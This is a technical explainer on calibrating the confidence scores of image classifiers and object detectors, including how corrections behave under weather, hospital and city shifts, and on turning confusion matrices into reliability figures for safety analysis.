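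### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling applies to a single yes-or-no probability, such as the chance that a detection is right. It converts the probability $p$ to log-odds, multiplies by $a$, adds $b$ and converts back:

$$p_\text{new} = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Engineers fit $a$ and $b$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no probability is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$.

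The first example shows why the added constant matters. The detections at 0.9 should move down to 0.75 and those at 0.6 up to 0.70. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ corrects the first group but moves the second down to 0.55. Platt scaling with $a = 0.14$ and $b = 0.79$ corrects both. When Kuzucu and colleagues added the constant to an otherwise identical correction on COCO, the D-ECE fell from 10.0 to 2.4.

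Isotonic regression assumes no formula and can fit any function that never decreases. Its usual algorithm is pool-adjacent-violators, according to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). The algorithm sorts the calibration data by score, merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one has the lower observed frequency, and gives them their average frequency. For example, if equally large groups with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are right 10%, 35%, 30% and 70% of the time, the middle two are out of order. Merging them gives corrected values of 0.10, 0.325, 0.325 and 0.70.

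This flexibility lets isotonic regression correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it also makes the method more prone to overfitting. Overfitting is a particular risk at the highest scores. If the 20 highest-scoring detections in the calibration set are all correct, the fitted function outputs 1.0 for every later detection that scores as high. But if the true precision at those scores is 95%, all 20 will still be correct 36% of the time. A planner would then treat these detections as certain even though 5% of them are wrong.

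The evidence on whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression is better is mixed. Isotonic regression had the lower LaECE₀ on all 14 of Kuzucu and colleagues' detectors, usually by about 2 points. But LaECE₀ uses bins, and Berta and colleagues found that binned calibration measures favour stepped corrections such as isotonic regression. On the bin-free LaACE₀, the two methods were nearly equal for Deformable DETR, with isotonic regression 0.4 points better on COCO and 0.4 worse on Cityscapes. When Berta and colleagues ranked methods by Brier score, smooth corrections beat stepped ones, and Platt scaling of the log-odds came first on yes-or-no image tasks. Platt scaling is the safer first choice, and isotonic regression is worth trying if the reliability diagram still shows a bend afterwards.

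### Separate corrections for each class

Classes often have different errors, as the cars and cyclists did above, and a single correction cannot fix them all. On the camera detector of Beemelmanns and colleagues, fitting Platt scaling to all classes together reduced the D-ECE only from 8.6 to 7.8, while fitting each class separately reduced it to 4.0. On lidar, the D-ECE was 10.1 with the joint fit and 2.3 with the separate fits. These figures are averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

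Fitting each class separately requires enough examples of each one, though the sources give no fixed minimum. As a rough guide, estimating a frequency near 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 detections, so an isotonic curve with ten well-estimated steps needs several hundred detections of a class, spread over the range of scores. Platt scaling and temperature scaling can work with fewer because they use all the detections to fit two numbers and one number, respectively. For comparison, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted their COCO corrections on images with roughly 19,000 labelled objects in 80 classes, or about 230 per class on average.

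Very rare classes remain hard to calibrate. On LVIS, a dataset with over 1,000 classes, some classes had only one labelled object in the calibration set. Isotonic regression still reduced one detector's LaECE₀ from 25.2 to 17.1, but the remaining error was about twice that on COCO. Engineers can let rare classes share a correction with similar ones, at the risk of hiding a difference between them.

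For a classifier with many classes, a single correction can adjust all the logits together instead of fitting each class separately. Matrix scaling does this by replacing each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues found that it overfitted and did little better than temperature scaling, which has one parameter. When they added penalties adapted to the number of samples and classes, matrix scaling ranked first on average in their tests with three or more classes.

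### What a correction cannot change

Temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest for an image. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ preserves the order of the detections it applies to, and isotonic regression does too, except that it can create ties. *h-calibration* (2025) notes that a strictly increasing correction can therefore leave accuracy unchanged. For the same reason, it can't repair a bad ranking. If a detector gives a signpost a score of 0.95 and a real pedestrian 0.60, none of these corrections can move the pedestrian above the signpost unless the detector labels them differently and each label has its own correction.

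Correcting each class separately preserves the order of scores only within each class. If a pedestrian score of 0.70 drops to 0.55 and a cyclist score of 0.60 rises to 0.65, their order reverses, which can change the reported label when both scores describe the same object. None of the methods can add an object that the detector missed, and all of them assume that later data resemble the calibration set.

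A correction changes which detections pass a fixed threshold. At $T = 2$, the pedestrian in the earlier example drops from 0.94 to 0.74, so a system that acts only on scores above 0.8 would ignore it. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore use two thresholds for each class. The first removes low-scoring detections before they fit the correction, so that the many near-zero scores do not dominate the fit. They choose the second using the corrected scores, and it determines which detections the system reports.

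## Testing calibration when conditions change

In most of the tests described so far, researchers fitted and tested each correction on the same kind of images, but a car may encounter different kinds on the road. In a harder test, researchers fit the correction on familiar data and then measure the calibration error in new weather, in another city or hospital, or with a different sensor. They don't refit the correction, because a system that encounters fog for the first time has no labelled foggy images to learn from.

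A correction fitted on familiar images and then frozen can reduce or increase calibration error in new conditions. Suppose a detector reports 0.90 confidence on familiar images but is right 80% of the time, so the correction lowers 0.90 to 0.80. If the detector still reports 0.90 in fog but is right only 60% of the time, the correction reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.30 to 0.20. Now suppose another detector reports 0.80 on familiar images but is right 90% of the time, so its correction raises 0.80 to 0.90. If it still reports 0.80 in fog and is also right only 60% of the time, the correction increases the gap from 0.20 to 0.30.

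Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that temperature scaling works well on images like those in the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that it often fails under even moderate distribution shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*.

### Natural shifts in image classification

Researchers can test calibration under new conditions by adding artificial noise or blur to test images, or by collecting images that differ in real ways. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used real differences because results on artificial corruptions do not always carry over to real ones. Their eight tasks include mammograms from new scanners, tissue slides with a different stain, eye photographs from other countries, images from wildlife cameras in new places, and sketches and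 paintings in place of photographs.

The researchers trained six network designs from scratch on every task. They also fine-tuned four foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, and added a fifth for the medical tasks. They used five training losses for each combination of network and task, which produced 420 models. They then compared ten ways of correcting the models' probabilities after training.

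Without any later correction, the best training loss combined two penalties on confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower figure (97.5% for two classes at the setting used). Entropy regularisation rewards predictions that spread probability over several classes. For networks trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, it halved the error of ordinary training. Neither penalty worked as consistently alone. With a later correction, however, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

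Roschewitz and colleagues improved the correction most by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class and used about one texture for every ten ordinary images. Temperature scaling with these images worked at least as well under shift as a more complicated method that other researchers had designed for the purpose.

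Adding the textures can reduce overconfidence when conditions change, but it can also make the network underconfident on familiar images. Suppose a two-class network reports 0.90 for every image and is right on 900 of 1,000 calibration images, so it needs no correction. Now add 100 textures, each with a target of 50% for both classes, and suppose the network reports 0.90 for these too. The average target for the reported class becomes (900 + 50)/1,100 = 0.864, and the best temperature lowers every 0.90 to that value. If accuracy drops to 80% at a new hospital, the calibration error is 6.4 percentage points instead of 10. On familiar images, where the network is still right 90% of the time, the error rises from zero to 3.6 points.

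Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. The textures give the correction no information about new scanners or countries. Using them lowers the network's confidence everywhere, which helps only if accuracy falls.

Fine-tuned foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had one of the best corrections. A further experiment indicated that the advantage came from pretraining, not model size. The improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects the foundation models' higher accuracy. Correction with textures still helped these models, and for temperature scaling it gave the lowest average of familiar and shifted error on six of the eight tasks.

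Ensembles of three networks were also better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction the researchers used. Correcting each network before averaging gave lower errors under shift, while correcting the average gave lower errors on familiar images. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If three calibrated networks give the same image 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the average is 0.80, and a correction fitted afterwards on familiar images would tend to raise it again. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, probably because it lowered their confidence a second time. The best results came from fine-tuned foundation models that the researchers corrected individually, without textures, and then averaged.

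### Satellite images under cloud

The advantage of foundation models may not extend to those trained for a special purpose. Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. They then added artificial cloud to the test images of four datasets, at five levels from about 20% to complete cover.

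On clean images, the satellite encoders had an average ECE of 0.034 and the general ones 0.038. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, but confidence fell much less. Temperature scaling, which the researchers fitted on 400 clean images, slightly increased ECE under cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general ones. The encoders were already so well calibrated on clean images that fitting the temperature on those images changed their confidence very little.

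Results on clean images also did not show which encoder to choose. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error with and without cloud and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. At the third cloud level, τ was 0.07. Swin-Tiny, a general encoder, had by far the lowest calibration error at that level (0.09) but was only average when the researchers blurred the images instead.

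Ensembles helped much less here than in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues. With one satellite encoder, averaging five classifiers lowered the error by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The two results are compatible because Roschewitz and colleagues averaged whole networks, whereas these five classifiers all received the same features from one encoder, which limited how much their predictions could differ. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

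A common safeguard is to send the least confident predictions to a person. On clean images this raises the accuracy of the remaining predictions, but the gain from setting aside the least confident 10% fell to zero as the cloud thickened, because too many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the encoders' features. Across their corruptions, the satellite encoders' features changed less than those of the general encoders. The similarity between clean and corrupted versions was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders, compared with 0.61 for the general ones. A classifier that receives nearly the same features will give nearly the same confidence. However, this is a correlation across a small set of encoders that also differ in design and size, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder, is a clear exception, with stable features but the fewest confident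 errors of this kind. The clouds were also artificial, so the figure of 0.400 is better evidence that clean-data correction can fail than of how large the error would be under real cloud.

### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Medical imaging has a case similar to the underconfident detector in the opening example. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). They trained the networks on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

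Both networks were underconfident on the familiar images, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, between 0.746 and 0.820. The researchers applied these temperatures unchanged to the new images.

| Network and condition | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
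| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong, without changing the answers. For example, a temperature of 0.746 raises a confidence of 0.72 to 0.78. Since the temperatures were all below 1, confidence on wrong answers was certain to rise in every case, so the four cases are not independent confirmations.

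Zhang and colleagues write at one point that temperature scaling slightly improved the overall calibration error, but their own figures show that the error rose in two cases, fell slightly in one and did not change in the other. The Brier score did not improve in any of the four cases. Temperature scaling made matters slightly worse for a doctor who reads a confidence of 0.76 on a wrong diagnosis.

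Some of this may come from the design of the experiment rather than the change of hospital. The researchers fitted the temperatures on only 202 images, which they had also used to choose the best version of each network. They had trained the networks to treat uncertain findings as positive but left uncertain cases out of the test at the second hospital. A network can look miscalibrated simply because the two datasets define a positive case differently.

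### Confidence that a model states in words

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also include a numerical confidence score in their answers. They generate this number in the same way as the rest of the text, although it looks like a per-image probability.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains such a model to output two confidence scores, one for its description of the image and one for its reasoning, and combines them with the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. Scores of 0.2 for the description and 0.9 for the reasoning give a combined confidence of 0.33. An ordinary average would be 0.55, which is too high for sound reasoning based on an unreliable description.

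*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this method on two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model. The training lowered the ECE but did not strengthen the link between the stated confidence and the steps that led to the answer. The study measured this link separately for the image description, the reasoning and the final answer, and found it weakest for the image description with every method and model size.

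These tests did not compare familiar images with shifted ones, so they don't measure the error in fog or with a new camera. They still give a reason for caution, because a stated confidence that depends little on the image may not fall when the image gets worse, and there is no obvious reason why it would. This is true even if that confidence is right on average over a benchmark.

### Detectors in bad weather

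The most detailed results for driving come from Beemelmanns and colleagues, who used nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They fitted corrections for their camera and lidar detectors on 40% of the ordinary validation data, then measured the detection calibration error (D-ECE) on the rest and on artificially corrupted versions of the validation data. The camera corruptions were snow, fog, motion blur, brightness and darkness. The lidar corruptions also included missing beams, missing points and misaligned data.

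The table gives the D-ECE in percentage points, averaged over the corruptions and three levels of severity.

| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, all classes together | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Density-aware isotonic, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

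The class-by-class correction was much less accurate under corruption. Its error more than doubled on the camera detector, from 3.0 to 7.4, and nearly quadrupled on lidar. It still removed over 40% of the camera detector's uncorrected error and about two thirds of the lidar detector's. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the corrected detectors came close to the uncorrected ones under corruption. This is true of the camera detector when one correction covers all classes, with an error of 12.0 compared with 13.0 uncorrected, but not of the class-by-class correction on either detector.

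This result is better than those for satellite images and X-rays, probably because the lidar detector was already overconfident on familiar data. Lowering its scores to correct that also brought them closer to the right level in snow. Differences between classes probably persist in bad weather too. If a detector is more overconfident about traffic cones than about cars on a clear day, the same may well be true in fog.

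After class-by-class correction, the miscalibration area of the box-position variances rose more for the lidar detector (from 1.5% to 5.3%) than for the camera detector (from 1.7% to 3.8%). On familiar data, the simple formula based only on an object's class and distance was better calibrated than the camera detector's raw variances. But the formula ignores the image, so it cannot widen its error bars when the image gets worse, and its miscalibration area rose from 2.4% to 7.4%. The area for the raw variances rose only from 4.4% to 5.1%.

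All these figures describe only the objects that the detector reported. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, explains why this limitation matters more under shift. Detectors first propose candidate locations, then classify them and refine their boxes. If fog prevents the detector from proposing a pedestrian's location, improving the later steps cannot recover the pedestrian. Engineers therefore need to measure the share of missed objects as well as the D-ECE.

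### Density-aware correction

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing corrections under shift on the network's features instead of its confidence. Beemelmanns and colleagues' density-aware correction does this for detected objects, using the feature density described earlier. Their detectors represent each possible object by a list of 256 numbers, and the researchers fit the density to the lists for correctly detected objects in the training data. For each new detection, the software calculates $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the density is above or below the calibration set's average. A strongly negative $z$ means that the object's features are unlike those of the correctly detected training objects.

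The density-aware version of isotonic regression replaces the confidence $p$ with

$$u = w_s\, p + w_d\, z + b$$

and fits the usual rising step function to $u$. Suppose the fitted weights are $w_s = 1$ and $w_d = 0.05$, with $b = 0$. A detection with confidence 0.80 and average density has $u = 0.80$. One with the same confidence but a density three standard deviations below average has $u = 0.65$. The correction then gives it the precision that familiar objects had at a confidence of 0.65.

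For temperature scaling, the density changes the temperature of each detection:

$$T(z) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s z)\bigr).$$

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so with the researchers' choice of $\gamma = 0.2$ the temperature can change by at most 20%. If $T$ is 1.5, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.81 for an object of average density and 0.77 for the most unusual object possible. This limit prevents extreme corrections, but it also restricts how much the method can correct confidence in severe conditions. In both versions, the researchers fit the weights only on familiar data, so the correction has to extrapolate from slightly unusual objects in clear weather to very unusual ones in snow.

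Beemelmanns and colleagues state that their method consistently outperforms the standard corrections. The averages in their tables support this for the D-ECE under corruption, but the margins are small and the results for individual conditions are mixed. The next table compares per-class isotonic regression with and without density on the camera detector.

| Corruption | Isotonic | Density-aware isotonic |
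|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 |

The density-aware version has the lower average error only when darkness is included. Over the other four conditions, plain isotonic regression has an average error of 7.2, compared with 7.4 for the density-aware version. On lidar, the density-aware version was worse in snow, fog and motion blur, but better with missing beams, missing points and misaligned data. By this measure, the plain version is therefore the better correction for fog on either sensor.

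The gain also depends on how the software estimates density. The results above use a normalising flow, a neural network that represents a complicated distribution and takes about 9 ms for 300 objects. A mixture of normal distributions takes 0.6 ms, but it gave the camera detector an average D-ECE of 7.43, practically the same as the 7.45 from plain isotonic regression.

The evidence is stronger for the location-aware error, LaECE, which also accounts for how well the box fits. On the camera detector, density lowered LaECE under every corruption, from an average of 24.3 to 22.2, though both figures are still very high. An unfamiliar object is apparently more likely to have a misplaced box, even when density is little help in judging whether the object is there.

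Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The D-ECE in Singapore was 10.1 without correction, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with the density-aware version, the clearest gain in the study. For box positions, the density-aware version reduced the miscalibration area only from 10.1% to 8.4%. That is still more than twice the corrected figure under artificial corruption, although the comparison is not exact because the Boston detector had less training data. On these figures, the method does not seem robust for box positions, though they describe it as robust because geometry changes little between cities.

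Roschewitz and colleagues had similarly mixed results with an earlier density-aware method for image classifiers. It helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and changed little on several other tasks. Density is worth testing as an addition to a class-by-class correction, but neither study shows that it is reliable in untested conditions.

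### Dropout and ensembles in crowded scenes

Ensembles were among the best methods for image classifiers, but surprisingly, they failed on nuScenes even without any shift. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged six runs with dropout and, separately, six trained detectors. On the camera detector, the D-ECE was 9.5 with dropout and 9.1 with the ensemble, compared with 8.6 for a single uncorrected detector. The ensemble also reduced the accuracy score, mAP, from 38.3 to 33.2.

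The cause is again the matching of boxes across runs, which is especially hard in nuScenes because its street scenes contain rows of traffic cones and barriers. The software also discarded every box that had no match in another run, so the results left out any object that only one detector found.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tried several matching rules and increased the number of runs to twelve, but the results were still worse than those of a single detector with a later correction. Earlier studies had reported better results on KITTI, a driving dataset with only three classes and less crowded scenes. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of combining boxes than against ensembles in general. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not test dropout or ensembles on the corrupted data, so their work does not show whether disagreement between detectors would be a useful warning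 in fog.

### States missing from the labels

In all these tests, the correct answer was one of the model's classes. Fog makes a pedestrian harder to recognise, but "pedestrian" is still a class. Sometimes the correct answer isn't among the classes. If a classifier's only classes are pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and empty road, its probabilities for a cloud of smoke must still add up to 1 across those four. Raising the temperature moves each probability towards 25% but assigns none to smoke.

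One possible example is from July 2026, when Zoox, a driverless taxi operator, recalled the driving software on 105 vehicles. The software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Quartz (2026) reports that nobody was injured and that Zoox knew of only one such event. Zoox said its update added heavy-smoke detection to software that could already detect emergency scenes.

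That wording suggests that the software had no category for smoke, but the regulator's description would also fit software that had one and recognised smoke unreliably. Engineers can correct an unreliable score with labelled examples, whereas adding a missing category requires a new output and new training.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driving system concerns a software component that should detect when poor visibility has degraded the system's performance. The agency began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and later opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

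In this case the state was on the list, but the software is suspected of not reporting it in time. Just Auto adds that in several of the crashes the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update to the component might have affected three of the nine incidents. If the component fails in the same fog that hides the vehicle ahead, the planner receives neither a detection of the vehicle nor a warning.

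None of this shows whether either company's probabilities were calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system reports a 99.9% probability of a clear road a million times, the road will be blocked about 1,000 times, and some of those may end in a crash. To detect miscalibration, engineers would need the probability the software computed each time and the outcomes of all similar moments, including the uneventful ones, but a crash count contains neither. The nine incidents among 3.2 million Tesla vehicles do not give a failure rate for fog either, because the number of drives through fog is missing.

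The cases are more useful for deciding what to test. Beemelmanns and colleagues' corruptions include fog and snow but not smoke. Adding smoke to the test images would show whether the scores for pedestrians and vehicles remain calibrated. Engineers would also have to label the smoke to find out whether the system recognises it.

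## Turning test results into reliability figures for a point estimate

Engineers get the reliability figures for a point estimate by counting its errors on labelled test data. These figures are easy to misuse because each one depends on which inputs the engineers tested and which total they divided by.

### Building a confusion matrix

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, takes a camera image of a taxiway and outputs the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading, the angle between the plane and the line. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) first divides each output into a short list of states. The heading states are 0 (roughly straight), 1 (pointing left) and 2 (pointing right). These states determine what counts as an error. A heading estimate that is several degrees off counts as correct if it falls in the same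 state as the true heading, while a tiny error that crosses a boundary counts as a mistake.

The next step is to gather labelled images that represent the conditions of use. Păsăreanu and colleagues had 11,108 images from Boeing and assumed they were independent samples of what the plane's camera would record in operation. They ran the network on every image and counted how often each true state led to each report. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives the percentages in brackets.

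| True heading | Reported 0 | Reported 1 | Reported 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| 1 (left) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) | 2,101 |
| 2 (right) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

If $C_{ij}$ is the count in row $i$ and column $j$, each percentage is an estimate of

$$P(\text{report } j \mid \text{state } i) = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

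The network is correct on 70% of all the images, but on only about half of those in which the plane points right. Accuracy varies even more for distance from the centre line. It is 62% overall, but of the 398 images taken far to the left of the line, where a plane most needs a correction, the network placed 25% correctly and reported 38% as on the line.

Labels are harder to obtain once a system is in use. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later sensor data usually show whether that was right. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to use a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad's statistics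 do not account for mistakes in the labels this produces.

### What a report means

The rows give the probability of a report when the true state is known. A user has the opposite problem: the report is known and the state is not. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it also needs the base rates $P(\text{state})$:

$$P(\text{state } i \mid \text{report } j) = \frac{P(\text{report } j \mid \text{state } i)\, P(\text{state } i)}{\sum_k P(\text{report } j \mid \text{state } k)\, P(\text{state } k)}.$$

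In the test set, 63.3% of the headings are straight, 18.9% left and 17.8% right. For a report of "straight", the products are 0.675 × 0.633 = 0.427 for straight headings, 0.043 × 0.189 = 0.008 for left and 0.377 × 0.178 = 0.067 for right. The report is therefore correct with probability 0.427/0.502, or 85%. If the three headings were equally common, the base rates would cancel, and the probability would be 0.675/(0.675 + 0.043 + 0.377), or 62%. The next table adds a plane that heads straight 90% of the time, left 5% and right 5%.

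| Report | Right at test-set base rates | Right if all headings are equally common | Right if 90% are straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight) | 85% | 62% | 97% |
| 1 (left) | 46% | 70% | 15% |
| 2 (right) | 87% | 96% | 58% |

TaxiNet correctly identifies 96% of left headings, its highest rate for any heading, but more than half of its "left" reports in the test set are wrong. This is because it also reports "left" for 30% of straight headings, which are much more common than left ones. On a plane that mostly travels straight, about 85% of "left" reports would be false.

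Engineers should therefore publish the counts or the row percentages, and users should combine these with their local base rates to calculate how likely a report is to be correct. A published figure such as "85% of straight reports are correct" applies only to places with the same mix of headings as the test. The recalculation assumes that a plane pointing left at the new airport produces the same kinds of images as in the test, so that the row percentages still apply.

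Base rates can also depend on the system's own mistakes. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model of the plane, if the network wrongly reports "left" when the plane is on the centre line, the controller turns right, which puts the plane in the state that the network recognises worst. They use the table to calculate the probability that such errors take the plane off the taxiway (see the section on planning).

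The same rule gives the chance that a pedestrian is present when the yes/no detector, which misses 4% of pedestrians, reports none. Suppose the detector also raises a false alarm on 2% of images without a pedestrian. On a road where 1% of images contain a pedestrian, that chance is 0.01 × 0.04 / (0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.98), or 0.04%. Outside a school, where 30% of images do, it is 1.7%, about 40 times as high.

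### Sampling error and empty cells

Each percentage in the table is an estimate from a limited number of images. The standard way to express the resulting uncertainty is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above it would have that probability. TaxiNet reported 91 of 2,101 left headings as straight, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 5.3%. It reported 1,017 of 1,972 right headings correctly, which gives an interval of 49% to 54%.

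TaxiNet never output "right" when the plane pointed left, but the zero in that cell does not prove the error is impossible. If the error's true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. With 2,101 images, the bound is 0.14%. At one image a second, an error at that rate would occur about once every 12 minutes.

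Păsăreanu and colleagues are less cautious about zero counts. They leave out errors that never occurred when they calculate confidence intervals for the whole system, and they write that the network does not mistake the left of the centre line for the right or the reverse. Their own counts contradict that last claim. The network classified 4 of 2,693 images from slightly left of the line as right of it, and made the opposite mistake on 4 of 3,304. It made no such error on the 398 images from far left, but with so few images the upper bound on the error rate is 0.75%.

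A safety calculation uses all nine cells together, and the chance that nine separate 95% intervals are all correct can be below 95%. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace the single probabilities with intervals and require that the whole set contain the true system at a chosen confidence. A simple way to achieve this is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the cells. Each cell then gets 0.56%, and the bound for the empty heading cell rises from 0.14% to 0.25%.

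### Showing that misses are rare

Engineers can also use the rule of three to work out how large a test must be. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, they need about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 independent cases with no misses. Only images that contain a pedestrian count, so if one image in 20 does, the test needs about 600,000 images.

A detector that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. With a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a miss. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A test that allows one miss needs about 47,400 cases, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Engineers should choose the number of cases and permitted misses in advance, because extending a test until the detector passes makes a bad detector more likely to pass.

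Counting every video frame as a separate test case overstates how much evidence the test provides. Frames of one pedestrian show the same person in the same coat under the same light, so a detector that finds the person in one frame will probably do so in the next. At 30 frames a second, 200 pedestrians who each stay in view for five seconds produce 30,000 frames, or 150 each. If all 150 frames of a pedestrian always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 200 independent cases and the upper bound would be 1.5%, not 0.01%.

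Real frames fall somewhere in between. If the outcomes within groups of $m$ cases have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ cases carry about as much information on the average error rate as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to only about 1,900 independent cases, which gives a bound of 0.16%. Counting one outcome per pedestrian avoids most of the problem if the pedestrians come from many different drives. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the independence assumption for a nuclear power plant's protection system and concluded that it can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

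### Separate tables for distance and light

A single confusion matrix for all conditions gives average rates that may not be accurate for any one condition. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, argue that detectors perform better on nearby objects and propose a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances. A thesis chapter based on their work, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, gives the counts for PointPillars, a lidar detector, on nuScenes. The columns of its matrices are the true classes, so dividing each count by its column total gives the rate for that class. The shares of objects that the detector did not find at all are as follows.

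| Distance | Pedestrians | Share missed | Vehicles and other obstacles | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 34.5% | 6,329 | 9.8% |
| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 33.3% | 14,442 | 13.5% |
| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 34.9% | 16,857 | 21.6% |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 33.3% | 15,410 | 28.3% |
| 41–50 m | 0 | no data | 11,327 | 38.4% |

The argument holds for vehicles and other obstacles. The average of 23% is more than twice the miss rate within 10 m and far below the rate beyond 40 m. Distance makes almost no difference for pedestrians, however. The miss rate of one third for pedestrians within 10 m is surprisingly high, perhaps partly because the matching rule considered a box's orientation as well as its position.

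The table has no pedestrians beyond 40 m, so it provides no miss rate at that range. Software that stores the missing value as zero would treat the detector as perfect there. The other cells are also less certain than they look, because the 6,019 lidar scans come from only about 150 scenes of 20 seconds each.

Engineers can also change what counts as an error. If a car would stop for a group of pedestrians after detecting any one of them, Badithela and colleagues suggest counting only whether the detector reported any pedestrians. Engineers then have to group objects in a way that matches the planner's decisions. In scans where the only objects within 10 m were pedestrians, the detector gave the right description 72% of the time. But a lidar covers all directions, so a scan could count as correct if the detector found someone behind the car but missed someone in front. When the researchers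 divided the same area into patches about as wide as a car, the figure dropped to 65%.

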